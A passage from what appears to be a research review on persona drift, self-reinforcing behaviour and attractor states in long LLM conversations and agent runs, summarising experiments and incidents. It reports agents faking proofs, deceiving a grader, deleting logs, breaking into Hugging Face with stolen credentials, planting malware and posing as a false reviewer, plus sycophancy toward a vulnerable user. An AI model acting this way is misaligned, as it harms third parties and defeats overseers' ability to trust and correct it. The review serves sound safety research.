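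The researchers assigned the roles in this experiment, and the assignment was still in the context when the harmful request arrived, so the models had not drifted by themselves. The paper's case studies come closer to natural drift. In one, a user became convinced that Qwen was conscious and that they were discovering a new kind of mind together. Qwen hedged at first, but when the user mentioned that relatives were worried, it told the user they were not losing touch with reality. In another, Llama grew close to a simulated user in distress and eventually endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind, without recognizing it as a sign of suicidal thoughts.

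These replies were misaligned, so drift from the Assistant can end in misalignment. But Lu and colleagues designed the conversations to bring out such failures, so the case studies don't show how often drift ends this way. The users also kept raising the stakes throughout, so the case studies can't show whether the harmful persona would have persisted without that pressure.

### Whether the user or the model drives the drift

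In conversations like these, the user and the model become more extreme together, and either could be driving the change. If the model's own replies are responsible, there may be a loop in which each reply makes the next more extreme. The model should recover as soon as the user changes the subject if the user's messages are the cause.

Lu and colleagues used embeddings of about 15,000 user messages per model to predict where the model's next reply would fall on the axis. The latest message alone explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the reply's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. They conclude that a model's position depends mainly on the latest user message and less on where the model was before.

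The first half of that conclusion is well supported, but the second half isn't, because the analysis never used the model's previous position as a predictor and so can't show that previous position matters less. The user's message is also partly a response to the model. If a model writes dreamily about its inner life and the user answers in the same tone, the user's message will predict the model's next dreamy reply even though the model set the tone.

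The weak result for changes in position does not settle the question either. If a user sends one emotional message after another, the model gets much the same input each time. The latest message would then predict the model's position but not how far it had just moved, whether or not the model's own replies had any influence.

A better test would keep the user's messages fixed and replace the model's earlier replies with more Assistant-like ones. Lu and colleagues came close when they replayed their case studies with the same user messages and used activation capping, which holds the model's activity within the Assistant's normal range. The harmful replies disappeared, so the user's messages were not enough to produce them. But the researchers applied the cap to the final reply as well as the earlier ones, so we can't tell whether the more Assistant-like earlier replies contributed.

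One case study gives more direct evidence on recovery. In the first message, Qwen was told to play an information broker who facilitates insider trading, and it gave unethical advice. The user then asked ordinary questions, such as how a hobby trader should do research, and Qwen's position returned to the Assistant's range. When the user next asked how to get a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the repeated runs, although its context still contained all its earlier bad advice.

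A few harmless questions undid much of the change, which is evidence against the entrenchment hypothesis. The recovery was incomplete, since harmful answers were still more common than without a jailbreak, when the three models gave them to only 0.5% to 4.5% of such requests. But the instruction to play the broker was still in the context, and it could explain the remaining failures even if Qwen's earlier answers had no effect.

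Other work confirms that a model's earlier replies have some influence of their own. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) considers tasks that a user explains bit by bit. An early misreading by the model stays in the context and can keep shaping its answers after the user has supplied enough information to correct it. On average, the model is more likely to be right if it sees only the user's messages:

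**P(correct | user's messages and model's replies) < P(correct | user's messages alone)**

*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) found that, in real conversations, replacing all of a model's earlier replies with one-sentence summaries often left the quality of its answers unchanged, partly because 36.4% of the users' messages made sense without the earlier conversation. In some cases, though, the model's earlier errors and stylistic habits spread into later turns. These studies are about mistakes and writing style, so they show that self-conditioning occurs in ordinary conversation, but not that it moves a model away from the Assistant persona.

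### Drift in long coding sessions

An agent may work for far longer than 15 turns. *CONTEXTECHO* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied drift using real coding sessions donated by users. The main session had 1,242 turns and 9,643 agent steps, where a step is a single message from the user or the assistant. The researchers cut it at 12 points and had each of 23 models read the text before each cut. They then asked the model five questions about itself as a coder, including its favorite programming language and whether it ever tired of bugs. They discarded the answers so that one measurement could not affect the next.

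For comparison, the models answered the same questions after meaningless filler with the same length and turn structure. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored every answer from 0 to 3. An answer that began "I don't have personal preferences" could earn a 3, while one that simply chose Python and praised it got a 0. Ding and colleagues define the *drift gap* as

**average score after filler − average score after the real session**

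Haiku 4.5 averaged 2.23 after filler and 1.40 after the session, a gap of 0.83. The gaps ranged from −0.15 for Command R7B, which became slightly more Assistant-like, to +1.00 for Kimi K2.6, which the researchers measured at only one of the 12 points. The gap was at least 0.30 in 17 of the 23 models.

The drift mostly affected the models' tone and how they described themselves. Ding and colleagues also asked a wider set of 25 questions. Among six models that drifted, the gap averaged 0.63 on questions about the model's relationship with the user, such as whether they were friends, about 0.4 on questions about tastes and experiences, and only 0.09 on direct identity questions, such as "Who are you?" On simple factual questions, 21 of 22 models showed no gap. After hours of coding, the models still identified themselves correctly but were more willing to answer as if they had a personal life.

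The score also uses one style of Assistant as the standard. Opus 4.1 showed almost no drift, which Ding and colleagues regard as an important puzzle. But it scored only 0.88 after filler, so it was already stating preferences freely and its score had little room to fall. The overall size of the effect is also uncertain. Across all 57 donated sessions, the average gap for Sonnet 5 was 0.17 according to the main judge, but the averages from five judges ranged from −0.12 to +0.17. The judges agreed, however, on which models drifted more.

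Some effects can be measured without a judge. When Ding and colleagues asked four Claude models for a single command with no introduction or formatting, the models broke the format 17.5 to 52.9 percentage points more often after a real session than after filler. This would be a problem for a programmer whose software expects a bare command, but it is hardly misconduct. Newer models usually kept to strict formats. On the coding task itself, the real session made the next tool call more accurate, probably because the session contained useful details about the task.

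Results for Claude Opus 5 show why drift should be distinguished from misalignment. In September 2026, it had a drift gap of 1.20, larger than any of the original 23 models, while GPT-6 had almost none. Yet Opus 5 almost never continued planted sabotage in the UK AI Security Institute's July evaluation. A model can therefore become much more casual after a coding session and still strongly tend to stop misconduct it finds in its own history. Ding and colleagues advise against using their scores to rank models by safety.

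### Little sign of a loop

All 23 models in the main comparison read a transcript from a Claude session, so some of the drift may be imitation of Claude's informal manner. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested how models drift in response to their own outputs.

The timing also argues against a loop. To find out when drift begins, Ding and colleagues cut the main session at many early points and measured the gap in four Claude models:

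| Agent step | Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.64 | −0.08 |
| 25 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.80 | −0.08 |
| 100 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 1.00 | −0.24 |
| 1,000 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.08 | 0.12 |
| 1,500 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.12 |

At step 1, the context contained only one message from the session, so accumulated replies cannot have caused Sonnet 4.5's drift. Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 took a few more messages to drift, but most of their drift had appeared by step 25. The later differences are small compared with the margin of error of about ±0.4.

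The gap didn't grow over the rest of the session either, whereas amplification would have widened it. Across the 57 sessions, it was present at the first measurement, a tenth of the way through, and then declined slightly. Ding and colleagues usually gave the models a fixed window of about 30,000 characters, which could have hidden a gradual build-up, but a rerun with the full text also showed essentially no change from start to finish.

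Finally, shuffled text from real sessions and text from an unrelated session shifted the answers about as much as the session itself did. If the models had been responding to the course of a particular run, shuffling its text should have changed the effect. It seems more likely that real working text of any kind prompts a more personal style than meaningless filler does.

### Why the two coding results differ

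Lu and colleagues found that coding keeps models close to the Assistant persona, but most of the models in Ding and colleagues' study drifted. Ding and colleagues suggest that length explains the difference, since their sessions run to thousands of steps and Lu and colleagues' conversations stop at 15 turns. Length can't be the main reason if much of the drift appears within 25 steps.

The choice of questions probably matters more. In Lu and colleagues' coding conversations, the user kept asking about code, and such messages keep a model near the Assistant persona. Ding and colleagues paused the coding to ask the model about itself, which is closer to the kind of message that pulls models away from that persona. The questions can't be the whole explanation, because the models also answered them after filler. But a coding session could make a model more likely to talk about itself when asked,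 with no visible effect before then.

The two studies also measure different things. Ding and colleagues pushed Qwen 3 32B's internal activity back towards the Assistant end of the axis after it had read a coding session. Its position on the axis recovered as intended, but its answers did not become more Assistant-like, and their scores fell by 0.24. They tried this at only one layer, so a different intervention might have worked. Still, a model could evidently stay within the Assistant's range on Lu and colleagues' axis while its tone changed enough to lower its score.

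The two studies' results conflict only for Qwen 3 32B, which had an average drift gap of 0.47 across the 57 sessions. Llama 3.3 70B stayed stable during coding in both studies, with a drift gap of −0.03. Neither study found that ordinary coding made a model more willing to cheat or cause harm, but neither gave the models much opportunity to do so.

### Assigned characters that fade

If ordinary requests can bring Qwen back from playing a criminal, they might also make models drop other characters. Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Persistent Personas?* over more than 100 rounds with seven models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash. A system prompt assigned each model one of eight fictional characters, such as the vampire Lestat or HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

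The researchers wrote or selected all the user's messages in advance. This avoids mixing up the effect of conversation length with the influence of two models on each other, as happens in experiments like Li and colleagues', where the models talk to each other. In one set of dialogues, the user interviewed the character about its life and tastes. In the other, the user made ordinary requests, such as a recipe for shortbread or a plan for four days in Lyon. At ten points along each dialogue, the researchers added test questions and compared the answers with those of the same model without an assigned character.

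The models drifted from their characters in both sets of dialogues, and did so faster when the user had tasks to complete. Their style and knowledge became less like the character's, and their answers to a personality questionnaire became more like those of the model with no character. The number of word patterns that distinguished responses with a character from those without one fell by 41%. None of the dialogues came near the models' maximum context length. Larger models kept to their characters better, but even the largest lost some of them.

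As the characters faded, the models in both kinds of dialogue also refused more unsafe requests, moving towards the safer behavior of the model with no character. For example, Gemma 3 27B playing Lestat was willing to describe how to hurt someone at the start, but refused after 102 rounds. In the interview dialogues, the models also began to refuse more harmless requests, so the change wasn't purely an improvement in judgment.

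This is a problem for the loop theory. The models had written every reply in these dialogues themselves, and the early ones were strongly in character. If reading those replies were enough to entrench a persona, the characters should have grown stronger or at least held steady. Bigelow and colleagues established a persona in a small model using planted examples, but here about 100 rounds of a model's own replies did not sustain one.

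The difference between the two sets of dialogues fits the idea that a model treats its own words as evidence about its character. A model interviewed as Lestat gives many replies that only Lestat would give, but a shortbread recipe it writes as Lestat may be much like anyone else's. Once a few replies slip out of character, they become evidence for the Assistant, so self-conditioning could also speed up the return to normal, although Luz de Araujo and colleagues did not test this. They suggest instead that the growing dialogue dilutes the character description until the model returns to its trained habits, which resembles attention decay.

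A misaligned persona might fade for the same reasons. Training would keep pulling the model back toward the Assistant persona, and most messages an agent receives concern ordinary tasks. If so, an agent that misbehaved at step 40 could be more trustworthy at step 400, provided the trigger was no longer present.

There are also reasons to expect a misaligned persona to last longer than the Lestat persona did. The fictional characters depended on a description at the start of the context, which got further from the model's latest turn with every round. A misaligned persona that arises during a run would instead be supported by the model's own bad acts, and each new one adds evidence close to the model's next decision. Ordinary work also gives an agent repeated chances to cheat, whereas a request for shortbread gives a model playing a vampire little occasion to act like one.

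Fictional characters are also easy to notice. Lestat's speech clashes with the Assistant's in almost every sentence, so the model's trained habits keep counteracting it. A dishonest coding agent can write exactly like the Assistant and act dishonestly only when a test fails. Training that pulls a model back to a helpful, professional tone would do little to remove that dishonesty, and measuring tone would not detect it.

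An experiment could distinguish between these possibilities by giving one group of agents an instruction to cheat and another group only a record of having cheated. Both groups would then do 100 rounds of ordinary work with occasional opportunities to cheat. If cheating faded equally fast in both groups, that would support the hopeful reading of Luz de Araujo and colleagues' work. If it persisted only in the agents with the record, the fading of fictional characters would be a poor guide to whether misaligned ones fade.

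## How long a behaviour persists, and where models settle when they talk to themselves

Assigned characters such as Lestat wear off over 100 rounds, but this doesn't show how long a single reply influences later ones. *Old Habits Die Hard* (Simhi, Barez and colleagues, 2026) estimated this by treating a conversation as a two-state chain, in which each reply either shows a certain behaviour or doesn't.

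### A conversation as a two-state chain

The researchers studied hallucination (here, any wrong answer to a trivia question), sycophancy (letting a user's attitude override the facts) and refusal. They ran 100 conversations of 20 turns on each of six question sets with each of three models, Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They put similar questions next to each other and supplied the first answer as an example, and the models wrote the rest. A program labelled the replies, mostly by looking for phrases such as "I cannot".

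On SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests, the three models' average probabilities were:

| | Next reply refuses | Next reply does not refuse |
|---|---|---|
| After a refusal | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| After any other reply | 0.33 | 0.67 |

These four numbers form the chain's *transition matrix*. Its *trace* adds up the two probabilities of staying in the same state:

**trace = P(present | present before) + P(absent | absent before)**

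For refusal, the trace is 0.90 + 0.67 = 1.57. If the previous reply made no difference, the two rows would be identical and the trace would be 1, so a trace above 1 indicates carryover from one reply to the next.

The amount above 1 is the matrix's second eigenvalue, which sets how fast the influence fades. A refusal is 57 percentage points more likely after a refusal than after another reply. In this simple model, the gap shrinks by the same factor each turn:

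**gap after n turns = (trace − 1)ⁿ**

A model that refused earlier is more likely to refuse again than one that didn't, by 32 percentage points after two turns, 6 after five, and 0.6 after nine. By then the chance of a refusal is about 77% whatever the model did nine turns earlier. The last column of the table below applies the same formula to the other behaviors.

| Behavior | Stays present | Stays absent | Trace | Turns until the gap is below 1 point |
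|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination, Natural Questions | 0.74 | 0.38 | 1.13 | 3 |
| Hallucination, TriviaQA | 0.44 | 0.68 | 1.12 | 3 |
| Sycophancy, confident user with a wrong answer | 0.25 | 0.89 | 1.14 | 3 |
| Sycophancy, unsure user with the right answer | 0.55 | 0.77 | 1.33 | 5 |
| Refusal, SORRY-Bench | 0.90 | 0.67 | 1.57 | 9 |
| Refusal, Do-Not-Answer | 0.89 | 0.70 | 1.59 | 9 |

In the SORRY-Bench chain, a streak of refusals lasts ten replies on average, so the log would show long unbroken streaks. But the chance that a streak ends is 10% at every turn, however long it has lasted, so refusal carries over from one reply to the next without becoming entrenched. If the billing agent's cheating followed the same chain, knowing that it skipped the test at step 40 would barely help us predict what it would do at step 49.

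A two-state chain can't reveal entrenchment, however, because it assumes that the chance of stopping never changes. Simhi and colleagues therefore also checked whether longer streaks are more likely to continue:

**Δₖ = P(present | present in the last k replies) − P(present | present in the last k − 1, absent in the one before)**

The effect of the latest reply, Δ₁, was by far the largest. Δ₂ and Δ₃ were much smaller but still positive, so a streak of three was somewhat more likely to continue than a shorter one. The paper concludes that longer streaks trap a model more strongly. But a streak of refusals may just mean that the conversation has reached a batch of requests the model would refuse anyway, as with Heckman's urns, which hold different mixtures from the start. Three turns is also very short compared with an agent's run.

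### How much of the carryover comes from the questions

The most persistent behaviour in these tests was refusing harmful requests. Developers want models to keep doing this, so persistence alone is not a warning sign.

When Simhi and colleagues shuffled the questions so that the topic kept changing, most of the effect disappeared. The average trace fell from 1.31 to 1.06, and the traces for refusal fell to 1.09 and 1.04. They take this to mean that a model's history influences it less when the conversation is incoherent. The original order could also have inflated the traces, because a model that refuses one request about explosives will probably refuse the next one too, even if its first refusal isn't in the context.

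To check this, they used a smaller pool of questions, so that Llama was asked the same question after different kinds of replies. With the question fixed, the traces were between 1.03 and 1.20, and the two for refusal were 1.17 and 1.05. At 1.17, the influence of one reply drops below one percentage point after three turns, compared with nine at 1.57. These numbers come from Llama alone, so they aren't strictly comparable with the three-model averages, but similar questions probably explain much of refusal's 1.57.

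Even the remaining effect may not come from the model's own words. A request the model refused was probably more alarming than one it answered, and the alarming request is still in the context when the next one arrives.

Newer, larger models show a similar pattern. Across the hallucination and sycophancy sets, six of the eight traces for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were 1.14 or lower. The highest was 1.40, for Opus 4.5 when users were unsure but had the right answer.

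### The "geometric trap"

Simhi and colleagues also looked for carryover inside the models. They averaged a model's internal activity at the first token of replies that showed a behaviour, did the same for replies that didn't, and measured the angle between the two averages. The angle was 34 to 67 degrees for refusal, 15 to 28 for sycophancy and 6 to 14 for hallucination. Larger angles tended to accompany larger traces, with a rank correlation of 0.78 across models and question sets.

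When a model switched from one state to the other, its activity turned only 77% of the way to the new state on average. The paper describes this as a *geometric trap*, in which the wide gap between the two states tends to keep a model where it is, and some of the old state lingers even after the model leaves it.

Shuffling the conversations hardly changed the angles but removed most of the carryover, so a wide gap cannot by itself hold a model in place. Refusal had the widest angles but made some of the most complete turns, at 94% on SORRY-Bench. Simhi and colleagues acknowledge that they have shown a correlation, not a cause. Refusals may simply open very differently from answers, which would produce a wide angle at the first token whether or not the model was trapped.

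### Settling on an action while thinking

A model also reads its own words within a single turn, when it thinks before acting. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b navigate a small grid, where it had to fetch a key and unlock a door to reach a goal. They cut off its thinking at nearly 100,000 points, forced it to choose one of four moves at each point, and recorded each move's probability.

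The model's preferred move changed six times on average before it settled, and in the median decision it settled 49% of the way through the thinking. Okcu and colleagues defined the settling point as the last change, so the preference could not change after it. A better measure is the chance of a change between consecutive checkpoints, which fell from 13.3% in the first tenth of the thinking to 1.9% in the last. When the model stated its choice in words, it usually did so hundreds of tokens after the preference had settled.

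The model becomes less likely to change its preferred move as its thinking goes on, which looks like entrenchment on a very small scale. We would also expect this from a model that has finished working out the answer. But the model did not steadily correct itself. Its preferred move was one of the best available at only 76.7% of the checkpoints, and it switched from a good move to a bad one 161 times. In 66 of those cases it still answered all six test questions about its situation correctly.

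The model's written thinking strongly influenced which move it chose. In one test, the researchers showed it one position followed by the beginning of its thinking about another. It gave a probability of 60% to 67% to the move that matched the borrowed thinking, and only 13% to 17% to the move it had originally chosen for the position shown. Similarly, an agent that begins by reasoning that a failing test doesn't matter could end up skipping the test. Thinking may therefore entrench a bad choice, even though it seemed to protect Qwen3 from its past errors in the running-sum experiment.

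The lock is fairly weak, though. One added sentence in favor of the model's second choice changed its preference in 62.5% of cases, even when the move it went on to make already had a probability of at least 95%. The model also couldn't see its earlier moves or earlier thinking when it began each decision, so the experiment can't show whether a choice at one step persists into the next.

In *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, Mehta and Datta (2026) studied settling over several steps by running Llama-3.1-70B ten times on each of 100 questions that required searching for documents. When the ten runs had similar internal activity at step four, they also tended to be of similar length. But the similarity of the documents they had retrieved predicted similarity in length better, and controlling for it removed the association. Agents may therefore settle because they read the same evidence, rather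 than because of their own earlier outputs. The runs' internal activity was also about as similar on questions the model consistently got wrong as on those it got right, so detecting that an agent has settled would not show whether it has settled on something bad.

### Models talking to themselves

When two copies of a model talk to each other, almost all of their input is the model's own output, because no user or task supplies new material. The *System Card* for Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic, 2025) reports the best-known result, from 200 open-ended conversations of 30 turns each. In at least 90% of them, the copies quickly turned to consciousness and their own existence. They then moved to profuse thanks and spiritual language, and by the end most were discussing cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, empty space or emoji (one conversation contained 2,725 spiral emoji). Anthropic calls this pattern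 the "spiritual bliss" attractor and did not intentionally train for it.

In his essay *The Claude Bliss Attractor* (2025), Scott Alexander suggests that when two copies of Claude talk to each other, the loop magnifies a bias too small to notice in an ordinary reply. If each message is slightly more mystical than the last, 30 turns are enough to produce a large shift. An ideal predictor's beliefs would not drift on average, but each copy reads the other's messages as coming from a user, so that argument doesn't strictly apply here.

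The copies also took time to reach the spiritual stage. When they could end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns, typically before reaching that stage.

Other models settle into different patterns. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a page of notes on later tests of Claude models, reports that the most common topic was "performativity" for Opus 4.6 and the conversation itself for Haiku 4.5. *Section 7* of the same notes reports that half of Claude Mythos Preview's conversations centered on uncertainty, and that 55% ended in "coherent meta-loops" instead of bliss. In the forum post *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, two copies of GPT-5.2 revised a template for a "Growth Contract" and asked each other for personal details that neither could supply.

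Models other than Claude also reach the bliss state. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) ran five conversations of 60 messages with each of seven models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B reached the bliss state within the first half of the conversation and stayed there. Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT-4.1 nano mostly did not reach it.

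Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, studied 20-turn debates between models on 20 controversial topics. They converted the final replies into vectors that represent their meaning and subtracted the average for each topic. When models debated copies of themselves, each model's final vectors were closer to one another than to those of any other model. They found the same pattern when they gave both speakers a neutral role and when they repeated some of the debates.

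They then paired different models and measured how far each one moved towards its partner's usual endpoint, from 0 (no movement) to 1 (reaching the endpoint). Claude Haiku averaged 0.27 and GPT-4.1 nano averaged 0.67. Haiku's habit of commenting on the conversation also spread to its partners. If a misaligned persona spread in the same way, the outcome would depend heavily on which models were paired.

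Models debating copies of themselves could reliably settle into a manner of speaking, but their opinions did not consistently become more extreme. In debates between different models, some softened their assigned positions, a GPT model assigned to oppose a proposal came to support it more, and Grok 4.1 kept its strong position throughout.

### Attractors and habits of style

Any stylistic habit will look like an attractor if a model repeats it for 30 turns. But a habit should already be visible in the first reply, whereas conversations that begin differently should converge on an attractor and return to it after a disturbance. The debates in Ko and Geiping's study started close together and separated only gradually, which suggests more than a habit. However, Ko and Geiping did not disturb a settled conversation to see whether it would return to its earlier state.

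Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, had gpt-4o-mini repeatedly extend a growing text for 30 steps and inserted up to 400 tokens partway through. Kaplanski then sorted the final texts into groups by similarity and compared each disturbed run with an undisturbed twin. Up to about 67% of the disturbed runs ended in a different group from their twin. But 35% of undisturbed pairs also ended in different groups, so the insertions accounted for at most about 32 percentage points of that 67%.

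Changes lasted more often when the model could read more of its history. With only the latest 12,000 characters visible, 36% of runs left their original group after a 400-token insertion and were still outside it at the end. With the whole history visible, about half of runs did so, rising to between 75% and 80% when the insertion was 1,500 tokens. In the shorter context, the inserted text had usually dropped out of view before the end of the run. A run that seems to return to an attractor may therefore do so only because the model can no longer see the inserted text. For the same reason, a misaligned seed should matter for longer in an agent that keeps its full history.

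Some loops barely change in meaning. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) let three copies of a model talk for 1,000 rounds without a topic. The models tested included GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5. The vocabulary kept growing, but the last 500 rounds were on average only 0.19 away from the first ten, on a scale where 0 means the same direction in meaning and 1 means unrelated. None of thirteen interventions, including adding outside material every 30 rounds, reliably broadened the conversation. A single model reading only its own output levelled off in a similar way.

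Here the models settle without escalating, which suggests that a model left to respond to its own outputs may be unlikely to develop a new kind of misconduct, but may also be slow to stop one it started with.

The measurement method can also create an apparent attractor. The forum post *Mapping LLM attractor states* posed a probe question to models after various conversations and grouped their answers. One reader replied that the groups might disappear with a very different question, which would mean they partly reflect the question and not just the model's state.

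### Whether any known attractor is misaligned

When models in these studies were not pushed towards harm, none of the endpoints they reached was clearly misaligned. In Anthropic's automated audits, Claude Opus 4 entered the bliss state within 50 turns in about 13% of interactions, including some where the investigator had given it a harmful role. In one, it began by planning a covert network with darknet nodes and kill switches, and ended by writing "The gateless gate stands open." The bliss state drew the model out of a harmful role, but an agent that abandoned a database migration to write poetry would also be failing its user. Anthropic observed no other comparable states, and most interactions did not reach this one.

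Lopez-Sola and colleagues added harmful requests to the end of long self-talk conversations to test whether the self-talk had made models less safe. Safe answers became more common in every model that had room to improve, though only marginally in GPT-4.1 nano. The gains were larger after conversations that reached bliss, but these came mostly from different models than the conversations that didn't, so the bliss itself may not be responsible. A conversation about arithmetic also made DeepSeek V4 Flash more resistant to harmful requests. A long history of a model's own harmless talk did not weaken its safeguards, unlike a planted history of bad answers.

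*What happens when we remove safety-conscious refusal tendencies from a model*, a forum post, describes an experiment in which two copies of such a model talked to each other for up to 50 turns. When the opening prompt invited them to "deceive, scheme, or harm", they discussed in detail how to take control of the world from humans. The author did not find this surprising, given the prompt. The behaviour would be a misaligned attractor only if conversations that started with ordinary prompts also ended up there.

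The search has been narrow, however, because the copies had no tools, no task and nothing to gain from cheating. They therefore had little opportunity for the kind of misconduct that would matter in an agent. Mutual praise is also harmless between two copies of a model but may be dangerous with a person, as in Lu and colleagues' case study of Qwen and a user convinced that the model was conscious.

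## Escalation in long agent runs and real incidents

Unlike models talking to themselves, agents have tasks and tools, and over hours or days they build up a long history of their own outputs. Records of such runs come from simulations and, since July 2026, from two serious real incidents.

### Simulated businesses and societies

In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson had agents run a simulated vending machine business in runs of more than 20 million tokens. Every model failed badly in some runs. Agents misread delivery schedules or forgot orders, and some went on long tangents from which they rarely recovered. These failures did not cluster around the point where the context filled up, so lost memory is a poor explanation. The rare recoveries are consistent with entrenchment, but the agents were mostly confused rather than dishonest, and the business problems that had confused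 them persisted, which could also explain why they rarely recovered.

Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* describes a simulation with more misconduct. The company Emergence let agents interact for weeks or months in a virtual world with over 40 settings and live news from the real internet. Some agents went on crime sprees. The researchers attribute this to the agents having enough time to develop distinct personalities, which is close to the loop hypothesis. But time could also have mattered in other ways, since the agents shared limited resources and each had more of the others' conduct to react to as the run went on. Restarting one agent with an empty history in the same late-stage world would help show whether its past or its surroundings had led to its crimes.

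Agents can misbehave even in short runs. In *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on short simulated dilemmas in which an agent could break ethical rules to protect itself or serve its user. Most models misbehaved more than 65% of the time. The researchers designed half of the available actions to be harmful, so these rates don't show how often agents misbehave in ordinary work. Still, misconduct in a long simulation could clearly have causes other than its length.

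Google DeepMind recorded an unplanned case of cheating in a group of 100 agents trying to prove mathematical conjectures. The cheating began when harder problems arrived, according to the researchers' account, which skybrian quotes in the forum post *A case study on emergent cheating and whistleblowing in autonomous research swarms*. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that one agent began by working around a fault in the software that checked proofs. It then found a larger weakness that let it pass off unproved conjectures as proved, and saved the trick in its memory as a breakthrough. The platform added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents found the fakes while looking for good methods. Within half an hour, the group had "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

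The first workaround was fairly innocent, and it seems to have given the agent the idea for the fraud. This is a plausible example of one step leading to a worse one, although the harder problems also gave the agent a new reason to cheat. According to tbreak, 9% of the agents ended up as exploiters, 5% as converts and 24% as whistleblowers, while 62% solved problems unaware of the cheat. All the agents had the same parameters, so their differences must have come from what each had read and from chance.

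### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, reconstructs the events in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) from about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged. About 95% of the agents were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol.

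Each agent had to attack a target program through one specified weakness and retrieve a secret string as proof. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the programs can't be broken through the specified weakness, and the instructions prohibited any other attack, so many agents could not complete their task honestly.

On July 8, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible used a shared software store to leave a message asking for help. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but within hours more than 50 of them were using the store as a message board. They soon worked out how to compute the secret strings without attacking anything. They also wrongly believed that a grader would read their transcripts and reject any string obtained that way, so they organized large projects to deceive the grader.

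The attack on Hugging Face grew out of these projects. On July 10, an agent found working login credentials exposed on the internet. The group aimed to find private data on the site that would show how the grader worked. The agents got into the company's systems on July 11, and hundreds dropped other projects to join. Early on July 12, many runs stopped abruptly, for reasons METR could not establish. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on July 13. About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 took part in the attack.

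Earlier misconduct changed what some agents did later. Agents that had seen their secret string called themselves "poisoned", because they expected the grader to find it in their transcripts and fail them. Many then tried to hide the evidence by deleting or rewriting their logs. Poisoned agents also had less to lose. One with a large remaining budget hesitated to end its run for an experiment that would help the others, but agreed after reasoning that its own prospects were probably near zero already.

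This is what Heckman calls true state dependence, since an earlier act made a later one more likely. But the effect came from a change in the agent's situation, or in what the agent believed its situation to be, and required no change of character. An agent that wanted a passing score throughout would have had the same reasons to hide what it had done. The danger was also imaginary, because OpenAI had not switched on any check of how agents obtained the string, and they could have passed by submitting it on the first day. The agents kept up the misconduct for days because of a false belief about the grader, which they repeated on the board as fact.

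Much of the other evidence also favors a constant goal. METR had a model classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model classified 97 as wanting information about the grader or access to it, and 21 as wanting to help the other agents (an agent could have several motives). Agents new to the board joined the attack very quickly, so they did not need a long record of misconduct there before taking part. Some of the tendency also predated the incident. OpenAI researchers told METR that these models had been setting up unauthorized message boards since at least May.

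The agents still objected to some harmful actions. One proposed to the group that it email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. Another vetoed this as manipulation of a real person, and the first agent complied. A third refused to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines, though it kept using stolen credentials. But these objections rarely changed what the agents did, and no agent alerted a human. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." It cited pressure and the example of others, and did not mention its own past conduct.

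These findings are somewhat uncertain because most of the transcripts were too long for people to read. METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to search them and found that the model tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, so it may have made their motives look more reasonable than they were.

### A day and a half on the wrong target

The second incident involved far fewer agents and one much longer deception. *Incident Report* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to break into simulated computer networks. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In ten of the runs, between July 25 and 28, agents took 19 unauthorized actions against real people or organizations. Nine of those ten runs were by Claude Mythos 5, which did 43 runs in all, and one was by GPT-5.6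 Sol, which did 35.

The most serious sequence lasted about 34 hours. Willison (2026), a software developer, reproduces the timeline from the Institute's technical report. A Mythos 5 agent searched the internet for words from its task and found a public software project that it apparently mistook for part of the exercise. It proposed a change to the project's code that hid malicious code. It then tried several ways of getting the change accepted, including emailing the maintainers under invented names. When someone warned publicly that the change contained malware, the agent denied it and used a second account to pose as an independent reviewer who supported the denial.

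AISI adds that the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

The agent's conduct worsened during the run, as amplification predicts. AISI attributes this to the persistent pursuit of the assigned goal, which explains much of the sequence, because each failed attempt left the agent with fewer options. The cover-up also depended on the agent's earlier misconduct. If the agent had submitted an honest change, it would have had no malware to deny and no need for a false witness. As with the poisoned agents, the earlier misconduct created a new problem, which the agent then solved dishonestly.

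Every step still served the original task, so the sequence is not evidence that the misconduct outlasted its purpose. The initial mistake does seem to have lasted. The agent spent a day and a half on a project unrelated to its assignment, much as Serval's model kept counting from a wrong number.

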